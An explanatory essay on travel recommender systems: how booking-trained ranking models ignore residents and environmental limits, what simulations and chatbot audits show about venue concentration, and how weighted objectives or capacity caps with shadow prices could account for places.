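# Aligning travel recommender systems with residents, providers and environmental limits

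## How do recommendations affect people who never use the system?

A travel recommender system is software that ranks destinations, lodgings, sights or whole itineraries for each traveller by predicted interest. Some suggestions come before the trip, when a person compares cities on Skyscanner or hotels on Booking.com, and others come during it, when Google Maps or Tripadvisor suggests a nearby restaurant. *Behavior-Mining, Generative Conversations, and Collaborative Advisory* (Bellogín, Dietz et al., 2026) surveys the field and finds that most approaches serve the traveller's interests and the platform owner's revenue, and do not account for anyone else's interests.

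People who follow a travel recommendation go to places where other people live. A holiday flat has neighbours, and a beach can take only a limited number of visitors. Researchers working on aligning travel recommenders look for ways to account for residents' interests and environmental limits in the ranking. A third party here is any person, community or ecosystem that a recommendation affects, other than the user, the platform or the provider (whoever supplies the recommended item, such as a host, hotel or tour operator).

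### From logged behaviour to a ranked list

A recommender learns what to rank highly from recorded behaviour, its training signal. *JourneyFormer* (Zha, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a model that Airbnb, the home-rental platform, uses for search. Airbnb logs hundreds of millions of events a day, and the model uses six types: listing page views, booking requests, acceptances by hosts, cancellations, reviews, and customer-service tickets from guests or hosts.

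To turn this log into training examples, the engineers go back to past searches. Each listing that matched a search gets the label 1 if the guest booked it within the next seven days, and 0 if not. Searches that led to no booking drop out. A neural network then computes a score for every listing from the guest's history, the search itself (place, dates, number of guests) and the features of the listing. Write zᵢ for the score of listing i and yᵢ for its label. A formula converts the scores into shares pᵢ that add up to one, and training consists in adjusting the network so as to lower a penalty:

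pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

penalty = −Σᵢ yᵢ log pᵢ

If a guest booked several of the listings, the engineers first divide the labels by the number booked. If three flats score 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the guest booked the flat that scored 1, the penalty is about 1.4, and training shifts the network's weights so that this flat would score higher for this guest. Airbnb's engineers do this over roughly 900 million pairs of searches and labels. When a new guest searches, the model scores the matching listings, often tens of thousands of them, and places those with a higher predicted chance of a booking nearer the top.

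The vacation-rental recommender in *A Multi-Source Ensemble Approach to Candidate Generation* (2026) learns from clicks, visits to the payment page, bookings and cancellations. Academic researchers rarely have such logs, so they mostly use old check-ins from Foursquare or geotagged photographs from Flickr. Bellogín and colleagues point out that a check-in shows only that somebody went to a place and perhaps liked it.

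When engineers retrain the model on newer logs, the system learns partly from its own influence, because travellers have been choosing from lists that the earlier model ordered. This feedback loop can favour places that were already popular. The loop doesn't have to repeat often. In Airbnb's tests, the new model kept nearly all of its advantage for a month after training, and Zha and colleagues concluded that frequent retraining was unnecessary.

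Many travellers now start planning trips with a chatbot. Bellogín and colleagues cite a survey by the market research firm Phocuswright in which one in three US travellers already used generative AI for travel. The language models behind these tools learn from web text, which over-represents famous attractions. Web text also contains residents' complaints, which booking logs do not, but it is far from clear that this changes what a chatbot suggests.

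### One flat in an old town

Overtourism means visitor levels that seriously harm residents, infrastructure or the environment. EU Transition Pathways' *"Unbalanced Tourism" Summary* (2026) describes much the same problem and lists its effects as environmental degradation, strained infrastructure, social tension, a lower quality of life for residents and a worse experience for visitors.

On 26 July 2026, in the main holiday season, thousands of people marched against mass tourism through the centre of Palma, Mallorca's capital, according to the German newspaper Express (*Erneut Proteste auf Mallorca*). *Protest gegen Touristen* (Funk, 2026) lists their complaints as high rents, full beaches and too many holiday flats in the old quarters, while Rhein-Zeitung's *Erneut Protest gegen Massentourismus auf Mallorca* (2026) leads with housing shortage and pollution. Earlier that month, Euronews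 had listed Spain, Italy and Greece among the countries with the highest rent increases since 2019 and blamed tourism (*Where is tourism causing the steepest rise in local rents?*, 2026). The march is good evidence of what people are angry about, but it cannot show how much of the rent is due to tourists, let alone how much is due to ranking algorithms.

A couple might search for four nights in Palma in July and book a flat in the old quarter. Their booking would affect many people, and a log like Airbnb's holds much more about some of them than others.

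| Who | What the booking may change for them | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| The couple | A place to stay | The search, pages opened, the booking, perhaps a review |
| The host | Four nights' income | Listing, price, location, acceptance, ratings |
| Hosts whom the couple passed over | Four nights that may stay empty | A label of 0 for this search |
| The platform | Its revenue from the booking | The booking, as a success |
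| The family next door | Noise, and new faces on the stairs every week | Nothing, unless they complain |
| Someone looking for a year's lease | One flat fewer, if short lets pay better | Nothing |
| The bakery downstairs | More customers, or different ones | Nothing, unless the platform also recommends it |
| The city | Tax income, rubbish, fuller buses | Nothing |
| The beach and the sea | Two more bathers, more waste water | Nothing |

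One couple's trip has no visible effect on rents or the sea. The harm comes from many trips combined, but the training examples are single searches, each with its own label. Even a log that included effects on residents would therefore leave out some of this harm if it recorded only each booking's separate effect.

Neighbours can report a party or a noise problem through Airbnb's *Neighborhood Support*, a service separate from the one for guests and hosts. But the customer-service tickets in JourneyFormer come from guests and hosts. *How search results work*, Airbnb's public account of its ranking, lists quality, popularity, price and location as the factors with the most weight, and mentions no factor for neighbours. Homes close to popular landmarks tend to rank higher because guests like to stay there. The account is not a complete list of what the algorithm uses, so neighbours' complaints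 may still affect the ranking. Even then, reports of parties and noise would not cover the harm to people who could not find a flat to rent.

### Three degrees of absence

Every label in the training data is a tourist's decision, and a tourist who dislikes the results can change future ones by choosing something else. The labels only partly represent even tourists' views. A label of 1 means that a guest booked, but it doesn't show whether the stay was good, and guests who gave up without booking contribute no labels.

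The model treats the host as part of the item being recommended. It has plenty of information about the flat and some about its owner, and uses all of it to predict whether a guest will book. Zha and colleagues call good ranking "a triple win for guests, hosts, and the platform" because hosts receive more bookings. This is plausible for hosts as a group but may be false for an individual host. Balakrishnan and Wörndl (2021) observe in *Multistakeholder Recommender Systems in Tourism* that Airbnb hosts compete for the same travellers, so when a traveller chooses one rental, the others lose out. The penalty in the formula above does not depend on which host goes without a booking, or on whether that host lives on the income. Hosts can cut prices or take better photographs, and Airbnb also mixes different hosts into its results and helps new listings to show up well. These measures reduce the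 problem, but the model still does not learn to predict the host's welfare.

JourneyFormer does not represent residents or ecosystems. Its closest information about them is the location of each listing, which it represents by 14 nested cells, the smallest covering about a square kilometre, because location helps to predict bookings. Palma's old quarter would appear in the model only as a place where people book. Such gaps are common well outside tourism. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) note in *De-centering the (Traditional) User* that typical recommendation datasets hold little or no information about anyone except the consumer.

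### Why better prediction does not find the missing cost

Economists call such a side effect an externality. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) defines the term as an effect of a decision to consume, produce or invest on people outside the transaction, usually one that the price leaves out. Its main example is pollution. A factory owner weighs the direct costs of production against the profit, but doesn't count the cost of the pollution to people nearby. The private cost is then lower than the social, or total, cost, and the factory produces too much. In Palma, the couple and the host both gain from the booking, or they would not have agreed to it, but the price doesn't account for the sleep that the family next door loses.

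Even a recommender that predicted guests' choices perfectly would not account for the costs to neighbours, because the formula does not include them. Suppose two flats match a search, one in the old quarter and one in a modern district, and 60 of every 100 guests prefer the old quarter. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives the old-quarter flat a share of exactly 60 per cent. If a night there costs the neighbours the equivalent of €40, against €5 in the modern district, the best share is still 60 per cent. It would also be 60 per cent if the two costs were swapped or both were zero. Guests' choices are assumed not to depend on these costs, so neither more data on those choices nor a larger network can recover them.

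The assumption about guests' choices does not always hold, because some tourists share the residents' trouble or care about causing it. Crowds spoil a visit for tourists too, and a guest kept awake by the party upstairs may say so in a review. In a user study with simulated recommendations from Airbnb listings, Balakrishnan and Wörndl found participants sensitive to the interests of other stakeholders. Some of the residents' trouble can therefore show up in the log, though it is hard to say how much. It can even appear there as an attraction, because the noise from a street of bars may draw guests while keeping residents awake.

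Before JourneyFormer, Airbnb's team launched a new feature only if it raised bookings or nights in an A/B test, an experiment that compares two versions of a system on separate groups of users. A feature that measured noise for neighbours would have launched only if it also raised bookings or nights. JourneyFormer raised the number of guests who booked by 0.55 per cent and the nights booked by 0.82 per cent. The reported outcomes were bookers, nights and page views, so these results do not show how the extra nights affected neighbours.

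Economics has two classic remedies, and both need information that the log lacks. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters in proportion to the harm they cause others, which requires someone to estimate that harm in money. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties could bargain to an efficient result if property rights are clear, bargaining takes little time or money, and neither side knows more than the other. These conditions are far from met when a family would have to make a new deal with each week's guests, though it might manage one with the host.

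Rents are harder to classify than noise. When holiday lets push rents up, tenants lose and landlords gain through the price itself, which many economists would call redistribution rather than an externality in the strict sense. Either way, the tenant's loss does not appear in the system's log.

### Names for the people affected

Two classifications help to keep these people apart. Banerjee, Banik and Wörndl (2023), in *Towards Individual and Multistakeholder Fairness in Tourism Recommender Systems*, divide fairness in tourism recommenders into four kinds:

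- C-fairness concerns consumers, such as tourists and airline passengers.
- I-fairness concerns item providers, such as hotels and tour operators, who may lose out when the system favours popular items or gives some items too little exposure.
- P-fairness concerns the platform operator. (Elsewhere in the fairness literature the P often stands for "provider", an easy source of confusion.)
- S-fairness, or societal fairness, concerns the environment and those whom tourism affects although they take no direct part in the system.

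Society in this last sense includes residents who face pollution, traffic and higher housing costs. It also includes local businesses, city authorities and destination management organisations (DMOs), the public or semi-public bodies that promote and manage tourism in a place. In a review of 66 papers on fairness, Banerjee and colleagues found that researchers had largely overlooked S-fairness.

Burke and colleagues cover recommenders of all kinds and classify people by their relation to the transaction. Their consumers, providers and "system" (the organisation that runs the platform) match the first three groups above. Upstream stakeholders feel the effects through the provider, such as a songwriter whose song someone else performs or, in Palma, the person who cleans the flat. Downstream stakeholders feel the effects of what the consumer chooses, such as schoolchildren whose teacher picks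 a recommended book. Third-party stakeholders have no direct contact with the system but have an interest in how it works or feel its effects.

The family next door are downstream stakeholders because the couple's choice of flat affects them, and third parties because they never use the system. Burke and colleagues mostly illustrate third parties with regulators, such as agencies that police discrimination in hiring, but a regulator has powers over a platform that a neighbour lacks. The sea off Palma is even harder to classify, because Burke and colleagues treat environmental sustainability as a value that some stakeholder may hold, whereas Banerjee and colleagues count the environment as part of society.

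The broad sense of "third party" defined at the start covers the neighbour, the would-be tenant, the city council and the sea, and S-fairness is fairness towards all of them. How a business or public body is classified depends on its role in each case. For example, a restaurant that the app recommends is a provider, while a bakery that it does not list is a third party. A DMO that runs its own recommender is the platform. Balakrishnan and Wörndl faced the same overlap with national parks, which they list under both provider and society.

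The category "society" also includes groups that want opposite things. Part of a DMO's job is to attract visitors, while the marchers in Palma wanted an end to mass tourism. A ranking that fills the island's hotels in July might suit the DMO but leave residents of the old quarter worse off, and a single score for fairness to society could hide that difference.

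## What do systems trained on past visits do to places and residents?

In a feedback loop, a restaurant that an app shows less often gets fewer diners, so the next version of the model scores it lower. Many systems also have a popularity bias from the start, recommending already popular items more than users' interests justify. Bellogín, Dietz and colleagues (2025), in *Point of Interest Recommendation*, trace part of this bias to researchers' focus on accuracy, which favours popular places because they are easier to predict. But a place can disappear from the lists even without this bias.

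### How a café drops off the list

Suppose an app scores small cafés by their visits over the past four months, and users choose each café with a probability proportional to its score. All the cafés are equally good, and each starts with an average of one visit every four months. Visits are partly luck, and if they arrive independently, about 37 per cent of the cafés get none in any given four months.

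If the engineers train the model only once, a café that had a poor spring can still expect one visit in the summer. If they retrain it after every period, a café that had three visits can expect three more, but a café that had none gets a score of zero. The app then stops showing it, so it gets no visits and its score stays at zero. After three years, or nine periods, about 83 per cent of the cafés have dropped out. The expected total of visits is unchanged, so the remaining cafés average nearly six each.

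Real apps also use reviews and distance, and some help new places appear in recommendations, so a place with a score of zero may still be recommended later. How much of this would happen in a real city depends on how far people travel and how many customers a café can seat.

### Three simulated years in four American cities

*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) built such limits into a simulation based on GPS records from October 2016 to March 2017. It simulated 4,000 residents in each of the Boston, San Francisco and Detroit metropolitan areas and 8,000 in Chicago's, with equal numbers from four income groups. The GPS data don't include personal incomes, so each resident is assigned the income group of their home neighbourhood. Residents keep the dates and durations of their real trips, and the simulation changes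 only where they eat.

For each meal out, the program draws a search radius from the actual distances residents travelled to reach new places. It ranks the venues within that radius, leaving out any that have already reached one and a half times the residents' actual visits for that week. The resident then picks one of the top 20, with higher-scoring venues more likely to be chosen. At the end of each week, the program retrains the algorithm on the previous four months of visits. This continues for about three years. In a control version, the program trains the algorithm only once.

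The table shows results for four algorithms in Boston. Accuracy is scored from 0 to 1 and is higher when the venue a person actually visited is near the top of the list. "Unvisited" is the share of venues that no simulated resident visited in the previous three months, averaged over the last half-year.

| Algorithm | Ranks venues by | Accuracy | Income segregation | Unvisited, trained once | Unvisited, retrained weekly |
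|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | The resident's own past visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 15.1% | 45.8% |
| ItemKNN | Similarity to venues the resident has visited | 0.308 | 0.283 | 5.1% | 21.0% |
| UserKNN | Visits by people with similar habits | 0.271 | 0.225 | 19.3% | 61.8% |
| Markov | Where everyone tends to go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 12.0% | 47.1% |
| Residents' real visits | – | – | 0.291 | – | – |

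With weekly retraining, between 21 and 71 per cent of venues across the four areas lost every simulated visitor, compared with 5 to 30 per cent without it. To find the share of the loss due to retraining, Weng and colleagues divide the difference between the two percentages by the percentage with retraining. For UR-POI in Boston this gives (45.8 − 15.1) / 45.8, or 67 per cent. The share was between 55 and 75 per cent for every algorithm in every area. The losses were heaviest in neighbourhoods that started with few visits, and somewhat heavier in poorer ones.

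A venue in the "unvisited" column may still be busy, because the simulation leaves unchanged the visits of everyone else in the data, between 65,000 and 291,000 people per area. The study also doesn't report how many venues would have gone three months without a simulated visitor if residents had kept to their real habits. When residents in Boston chose at random among the venues within reach, only 3 per cent of venues went unvisited, so the limits on distance and capacity cannot explain the losses.

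### Who eats next to whom

The segregation column concerns residents. For each person, the researchers work out what share of the people around them at food venues belongs to each income group, weighted by time spent. If the four shares are a₁ to a₄, then

S = ⅔ × (|a₁ − ¼| + |a₂ − ¼| + |a₃ − ¼| + |a₄ − ¼|)

S is 0 when a person meets all four groups equally and 1 when they meet only one group. Shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give an S of about 0.27, slightly below Boston's average of 0.29.

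The most accurate algorithm, UR-POI, left people 15 to 21 per cent more segregated than they really were. It predicts well because people tend to return to familiar places, and it sends them back to those places even more often. In Boston, the poorest group was already the most segregated, and its segregation score rose from 0.360 to 0.413. Across the four algorithms, greater accuracy came with greater segregation in every area.

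Accuracy is a much worse predictor of which algorithm will leave venues unvisited. UserKNN ranked third on accuracy but left the most venues unvisited in all four areas, because it sent many people to the same places. Those people did mix more with people of different incomes. A platform that switched from UR-POI to ItemKNN would leave fewer venues unvisited and increase income mixing, while losing only 4 to 5 per cent of its accuracy.

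First-time visitors have no past visits in a city, so a recommender for tourists has to rely on other people's visits. In this simulation, that could help or harm small venues. LightGCN, a neural network that learns this way, left just 18 per cent of venues unvisited in Boston, the only city where the researchers tried it. But all the simulated people are residents, and tourists may behave differently.

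### Moving less popular venues up the list

Weng and colleagues also tested a form of re-ranking, which means changing the order of an existing list to serve a further goal. Their method, tail-boost, gives each venue a new score:

new score = (1 − λ) × old score + λ × u, where u = 1 / log(2 + n)

Here n is the number of residents who visited the venue in the past four months, so u is larger for less popular venues. The program rescales each of the two parts to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. The weight λ sets how strongly the list favours less popular venues.

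In Boston, the researchers chose the largest simulated weight that reduced each algorithm's accuracy by no more than 15 per cent. Accuracy fell by 11 to 15 per cent, and the number of unvisited venues by 54 to 75 per cent. Segregation fell by 4 to 14 per cent under three algorithms and rose by 1 per cent under Markov. With UR-POI, people were still 13 per cent more segregated than in reality, down from 21 per cent. These figures come from one simulation per algorithm, though five repeated runs at fixed weights also showed large drops in unvisited venues.

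Accuracy here means how well the new list predicts past visits, so the drop in accuracy may overstate what diners lose. Someone might enjoy an unfamiliar restaurant that no record of past visits would predict. The method might send people to places where they feel out of place, so the researchers measured the share of each person's venues where their own income group made up at least half the clientele. This share rose under three algorithms and fell by 8 per cent under ItemKNN.

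A second method, xQuAD, worked much less well. It matches the share of less popular venues in each person's list to the share in their history. The number of unvisited venues fell by at most 9 per cent, and in one setting it rose slightly. Most people's histories contain few such venues, so the lists matched to them also contain few.

These headline figures all assume that residents follow the recommendations on every food trip, which is far from how people behave. When the researchers lowered this rate to between 25 and 75 per cent in Boston, the algorithms still ranked the same on segregation, but fewer venues lost all their visitors. The simulation is therefore better evidence for how the algorithms compare than for how many restaurants a real city would lose.

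### New York and Tokyo

In *The urban impact of AI*, an earlier simulation study, Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026) varied adoption of the recommendations from zero to 100 per cent. They used check-ins from the app Foursquare in 2012 and 2013, which for New York covered 1,083 users and about 23,000 venues. They trained seven recommenders on the first 210 days and simulated the remaining 94, retraining weekly. When the simulated people ignored the recommendations, they either returned to places they knew or explored new ones, according to a standard model of human movement.

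The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all venues get the same number of visits and approaches 1 when a few venues get nearly all of them. They calculated it for each person's own visits and for the whole city. MultiVAE, a neural network, had the strongest effects. At full adoption, the average for individuals fell from about 0.2 to 0.09, meaning people spread their visits more evenly, but the citywide figure rose by 47 per cent, to 0.7.

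These results are compatible because people tried places that were new to them, but largely the same places as each other. In the original data, the most popular tenth of venues accounted for 33 per cent of the links between people and venues. Among the links to places that people first visited in the simulation, the share was 57 per cent. Results in Tokyo were similar.

ItemKNN, however, lowered inequality between venues by about 7 per cent compared with no recommendations, and two other algorithms lowered it slightly except at full adoption. In the four American areas, ItemKNN also left the fewest venues unvisited of the four main algorithms, although its visits were still more unequal when it was retrained than when it was trained once. The two studies use different baselines, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The New York simulation also ignores venue capacity, which probably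 lets visits become more concentrated than they could in reality.

### When popularity bias is small

Evidence from outside tourism is mixed. Weng and colleagues cite several simulations, including Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues' *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), in which each user's consumption becomes more varied while consumption across all users becomes less varied. They also cite a randomised experiment on the music service Spotify that found the reverse. A field experiment is stronger evidence about the system it tests than a simulation is, but the Spotify result may not apply to travel, because people playing the same song don't crowd each other.

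*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) reports a case in which the recommended items were even less popular than those the average user seemed to prefer. For places, Forster, Kopeinik and Helic (2025) tested models on four datasets of check-ins and reviews in *Exploring the Effect of Context-Awareness and Popularity Calibration on Popularity Bias*. Context-aware models varied widely in their effects on popularity bias. Calibration, which adjusts a list to match the popularity of each user's past choices, brought recommendations closer to users' preferences, at some risk to accuracy.

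This result may be good for users without helping residents much. If most visitors to Barcelona want to see the Sagrada Família, a perfectly calibrated system will send most of them there. The system would have no popularity bias under the definition above, but the streets around the church would be just as full. The weak results for xQuAD also suggest this.

### Chatbots and the places they leave out

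Since chatbots draw on web text, they might recommend a restaurant with few recorded visits if people write about it. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. Each question was for ten restaurants and included one of 320 invented profiles, which varied the user's age, sex and income and ranged from local resident to tourist.

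About 31 per cent of the names matched no restaurant in the researchers' database. Of the real restaurants within five kilometres, 94 per cent were not recommended for any profile. This is partly because 320 lists of ten can hold at most 3,200 names, and a dense city can have more restaurants than that within five kilometres. In a second test, which avoids this problem, the researchers gave the models a list of 100 real restaurants per neighbourhood and told them to choose ten. Invented names almost disappeared, but on average 41.5 per cent of the listed restaurants still appeared in none of the 320 answers.

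The models also tended to omit the same places. All five omitted the same 19 per cent of the listed restaurants, compared with an expected 2 per cent if their omissions were independent. Someone who switches chatbots may still not hear of these places. Newer models did only a little better in the open test. GPT-4o-mini never named 97.7 per cent of the restaurants, and GPT-6 Luna never named 91.1 per cent. Web search did not reduce this share.

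The models were much more likely to suggest restaurants that were busier or had more Yelp reviews, while average rating made little difference. But they suggested less visited, more distant and more expensive places to tourist profiles than to locals. Chen and colleagues projected that if 10 per cent of dining decisions followed the models, independent restaurants would gain about $14,000 a year each on average and each McDonald's would lose about $42,000. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots simply send everyone to the best-known restaurants, though the projection is not based on observed changes in where people ate.

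### A full count of restaurants in Bali

Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, studied Canggu and Ubud, two areas of Bali popular with tourists. The study started from a list of all 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars found on Google there. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, all with web search, then answered each of 96 questions several times. The questions came from invented users, such as a couple planning a date or a remote worker looking for a quiet café.

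In 2,208 answers, the assistants never recommended 85.6 per cent of the venues. Among venues with at least 50 Google ratings, the figure was still 72.6 per cent. The assistants made 9,791 recommendations, about two per venue, so random picks would have missed only about 13 per cent. People wouldn't want random picks for a date or a family dinner, but the gap is large. Recommendations were spread fairly widely among the venues that did appear, and the most recommended café received 1.9 per cent of them.

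Venues with their own website had 1.92 times the odds of appearing in the answer, after accounting for the other factors in the analysis. Having more reviews also raised the odds. A higher star rating did not, but it improved a venue's chance of coming first if it appeared. Pitenin reports a different result for hotels from Baig, Gillani and Ali's *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), a randomised test of twelve language models, in which a top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of selection by 31.6 percentage points. The results may differ because the models in that test were given the hotels and did not have to find them first.

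Norly, the company that paid for and ran the Bali study, sells tools for managing reviews and making businesses more visible to AI, so the finding that reviews matter more than ratings for being mentioned suits its business. But Norly published its analysis plan before the main data collection, and the results did not support one of its hypotheses, that a Foursquare listing helps. Both facts make the main count fairly credible. The advice to businesses is weaker, because venues with websites may also be better run or better funded in ways the study did not measure.

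Only one name in the Bali answers looked invented, whereas 31 per cent of names in the American study were unmatched. This may be partly because the Bali assistants could search the web, but the studies also used different methods. Pitenin checked unmatched names individually and found that many were nicknames or old names of real places, so some of the American "inventions" may be real restaurants too. The Bali assistants more often recommended places that had closed for good (93 times), possibly because old reviews stay online after a café shuts.

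### Famous sights and chatbots

For sights, the evidence points more clearly towards concentration. *The Concentrated City* (2025) finds that ChatGPT recommends far fewer heritage sites in Barcelona than tourists share on Instagram, and that the sites it recommends are closer together. Mellors (2025), in *ChatGPT and the tourist trail*, analysed 50 conversations and found that ChatGPT strongly tended to suggest iconic landmarks and busy tourist centres, and typically offered alternatives only when the user asked. Pitenin mentions a test in which a model asked about German Christmas markets kept naming about five famous ones out of some 2,000.

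These small studies examine what chatbots suggest and do not track any tourists. In contrast, Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, found that language models recommending films usually had less popularity bias than traditional systems that learn from users' ratings. Telling the models to avoid mainstream blockbusters reversed the bias, but accuracy fell. An operator could easily try a similar instruction for travel, but film recommendations are weak evidence of how it would affect crowded old towns.

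A slower feedback loop is also possible. Later models may learn from reviews that visitors write, so places that chatbots omit now could have even fewer reviews in future training data. Chen and colleagues think the conditions for this loop exist, but they studied a single point in time and so could not observe it.

### What holiday lets do to rents

A restaurant that drops off a list loses customers. The tenants in Palma, however, were worried about the cost of housing. Economists have good evidence on housing costs, but their evidence concerns the number of listings.

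Comparing rents in places with many and few holiday lets cannot by itself show that the lets raise rents, because a neighbourhood that is becoming fashionable may attract tourists and richer tenants at the same time. To address this, Barron, Kung and Proserpio (2021), in *The Effect of Home-Sharing on House Prices and Rents*, predicted Airbnb listings across the United States from how attractive a postcode already was to tourists and how often people searched Google for Airbnb at the time. The method works only if rents in touristy postcodes had no other reason to rise faster just as these searches increased. In a postcode with a typical share of owner-occupiers, 1 per cent more listings raised rents by 0.018 per cent and house prices by 0.026 per cent.

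Garcia-López, Jofre-Monseny and colleagues (2020) used a similar method, among others, to study Barcelona in *Do Short-Term Rental Platforms Affect Housing Markets?* They estimate that Airbnb raised rents by 1.9 per cent in a neighbourhood with average Airbnb activity. In the tenth of neighbourhoods with the most activity, they estimate that it raised rents by 7 per cent and sale prices by 17 per cent.

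Restricting holiday lets seems to lower housing costs. In *Short-Term Rentals and the Housing Market*, Koster, van Ommeren and Volkhausen (2021) studied 18 cities in Los Angeles County that had severely restricted them. Listings fell by half, and rents and house prices each fell by 2 per cent. In *Location Sorting and Endogenous Amenities*, Almagro and Domínguez-Iino (2025) modelled the effects of tourism in Amsterdam. Rising rents hurt residents, but changes in shops and cafés partly compensated younger people, who liked them, and added to the losses of older residents.

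These studies show what happens when the number of holiday lets or tourists changes, but none of them measures the effect of ranking. A platform with no ranking algorithm might have caused much of the same rise in rents by making it easy to let a flat to strangers.

### How much crowding is due to recommenders?

Airbnb's new ranking model, described earlier, raised the number of nights booked by 0.82 per cent. If owners responded by adding 0.82 per cent more listings, the American estimate would imply rents about 0.015 per cent higher, or 15 cents a month on a rent of €1,000. This rough calculation covers one improvement to a system that already worked well, and it assumes that the extra nights are spread evenly. Years of improvements would have a larger effect, and so might a model that sent most of the extra guests to one old quarter. Still, ranking appears to affect rents much less than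 the existence of the listings does.

The share could be larger for crowds at particular sights and restaurants, because a list can move visitors between places even if the number of tourists stays the same. What an intermediary displays affects demand. Pitenin cites a study in which restaurants that just reached the next half-star on Yelp were 19 percentage points more likely to sell out in the evening. But those restaurants may only have drawn diners from others nearby, and mass tourism on Mallorca began decades before any of these systems existed.

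Chatbots may matter less than the audits suggest, at least for now. Euronews' *Travellers use AI to check room rates, not for planning itineraries* (2026) reports a study from October in which price checks were AI's main appeal to travellers. Someone who asks a chatbot only about room rates may have already chosen the city.

Mauro and colleagues note that researchers outside the platforms have not yet been able to run experiments on how place recommenders affect cities. The EU published rules for access to platform data only in July 2025. Until such experiments exist, it is reasonable to believe that recommenders affect which streets get crowded, but any percentage put on their effect would be a guess. An ordinary A/B test within one town would not isolate the effect, because both groups of users would be walking through the same streets. A platform would have to change its ranking for some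 whole towns, keep it unchanged for others, and count the people who turn up in each.

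## How can residents and environmental limits enter the objective?

A recommender's objective is the quantity that its software is designed to maximize or minimize. JourneyFormer's objective is a penalty for predicting bookings badly, so it doesn't account for residents. Engineers who want a system to consider residents or the environment have to add them explicitly. They can weigh the interests of a place against those of the tourist, or set a limit that the system must respect.

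Either way, somebody has to supply a number, such as the harm done by one more visit or the most people a beach can take. That number is hard to measure, but we can assume for now that it exists.

### A weighted sum

The usual approach is scalarisation, which means combining several objectives into one score by giving each a weight. For tourist i and destination j, the score is

score = (1 − λ) × tᵢⱼ + λ × dⱼ

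Here tᵢⱼ is tourist utility, how much the tourist would gain from the visit, and dⱼ is destination utility, how much the place and its residents would gain. The weight λ runs from 0, where only tourist utility counts, to 1, where only destination utility counts. *Trustworthy Recommender Systems for Multiple Stakeholders* (Ricci, 2026) uses a sum of this kind for city sights, with a destination utility that is positive for sights with room for more visitors and zero for overcrowded ones.

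Take 1,000 tourists choosing between an old town, A, and a valley, B. They all prefer the old town, but some only slightly. They form ten groups of 100. In the first group the old town is worth 0.05 more than the valley, in the second 0.10, and so on up to 0.50. The destination utility is 1 for the valley and 0 for the old town, and everybody goes where the system suggests. The valley gets the higher score whenever

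gap < λ / (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.18, the cut-off is about 0.22, so the system sends the first four groups to the valley and leaves 600 people in the old town. The 400 who go to the valley lose a total of 100 × (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) = 50 units of utility.

For a given mix of preferences, the weight fixes the share of tourists who go to each place, but the number depends on how many arrive. Suppose the old town can take 600 visitors a day and a weight of 0.18 looks like a good choice. If 1,500 tourists with the same mix of preferences arrive on a holiday weekend, the cut-off is still 0.22, so 40 per cent go to the valley as before and 900 end up in the old town. On a quiet day with 500 tourists, the system still sends 200 of them to the valley, at a loss of 25 units, although the old town had room for everyone.

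The weighted sum also assumes that a gain for residents can make up for a loss to tourists at a constant rate, and that someone has put both on comparable scales. The meaning of λ depends on those scales. If an engineer rescaled destination utility to run from 0 to 10 and left λ at 0.18, the recommender would send all the tourists to the valley.

### A cap and its shadow price

The alternative is to maximise the total utility of tourists subject to a limit on visits. Write n for the number of people in the old town and C for the cap:

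maximise Σᵢ tᵢ subject to n ≤ C

With 1,500 arrivals and a cap of 600, 900 people have to go to the valley. Tourists lose least in total if those 900 are the ones who mind least, the six groups (now of 150 each) with gaps from 0.05 to 0.30. These gaps sum to 1.05, so the total loss is 150 × 1.05 = 157.5 units.

The system can reach the same result without sorting all the tourists at once. It deducts a fixed amount p from everyone's utility for the old town and then offers each person whichever option is now better. Any p between 0.30 and 0.35 leaves exactly 600 people in the old town. This is the shadow price, the penalty per visit that just keeps visits within the limit. Mathematically, the limit has moved into the objective:

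maximise Σᵢ tᵢ − p × (n − C)

For a given p, this splits into a separate choice for each tourist, who goes to the old town if their gap is larger than p. The table shows how many do.

| Price p on a visit to the old town | 500 arrive | 1,000 arrive | 1,500 arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 0.12 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 0.22 | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| 0.32 | 200 | 400 | 600 |

To keep to the limit of 600, the price has to be 0 on the quiet day, about 0.22 on the normal day and about 0.32 on the holiday weekend. A λ of 0.18 is equivalent to a fixed price of 0.22, and λ would have to rise to about 0.24 on the holiday weekend. A fixed weight therefore does not enforce a fixed limit, and an operator who wants the limit has to keep adjusting the weight as the number of arrivals and their tastes change.

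The price also shows the marginal effect of the limit. One more place in the old town would benefit the person in the valley who most wants it by 0.30, and one fewer would leave somebody worse off by 0.35. The same method can set a minimum instead of a maximum, such as a minimum exposure for each provider.

A price cannot always meet the cap. If all 1,500 tourists had the same preference gap of 0.20, a price just below that would send everyone to the old town and a price just above it would send everyone to the valley. No price would produce a split of 600 to 900, so the system would have to ration places some other way. The example also assumes that tourists follow the recommendations. If half of them ignored the advice and went to the old town, 750 people would be there even if the system recommended the valley to all 1,500, and no price could meet the cap.

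### How the price resembles a tax

Road tolls can work like Pigou's tax. *Trust but Verify* (2021) explains that drivers who choose their own fastest route ignore the delay they cause everyone else, so total travel time is longer than necessary. The right tolls lead selfish drivers to routes that minimise total travel time. A shadow price changes a ranking in much the same way, except that no tourist pays it and the city gets no revenue.

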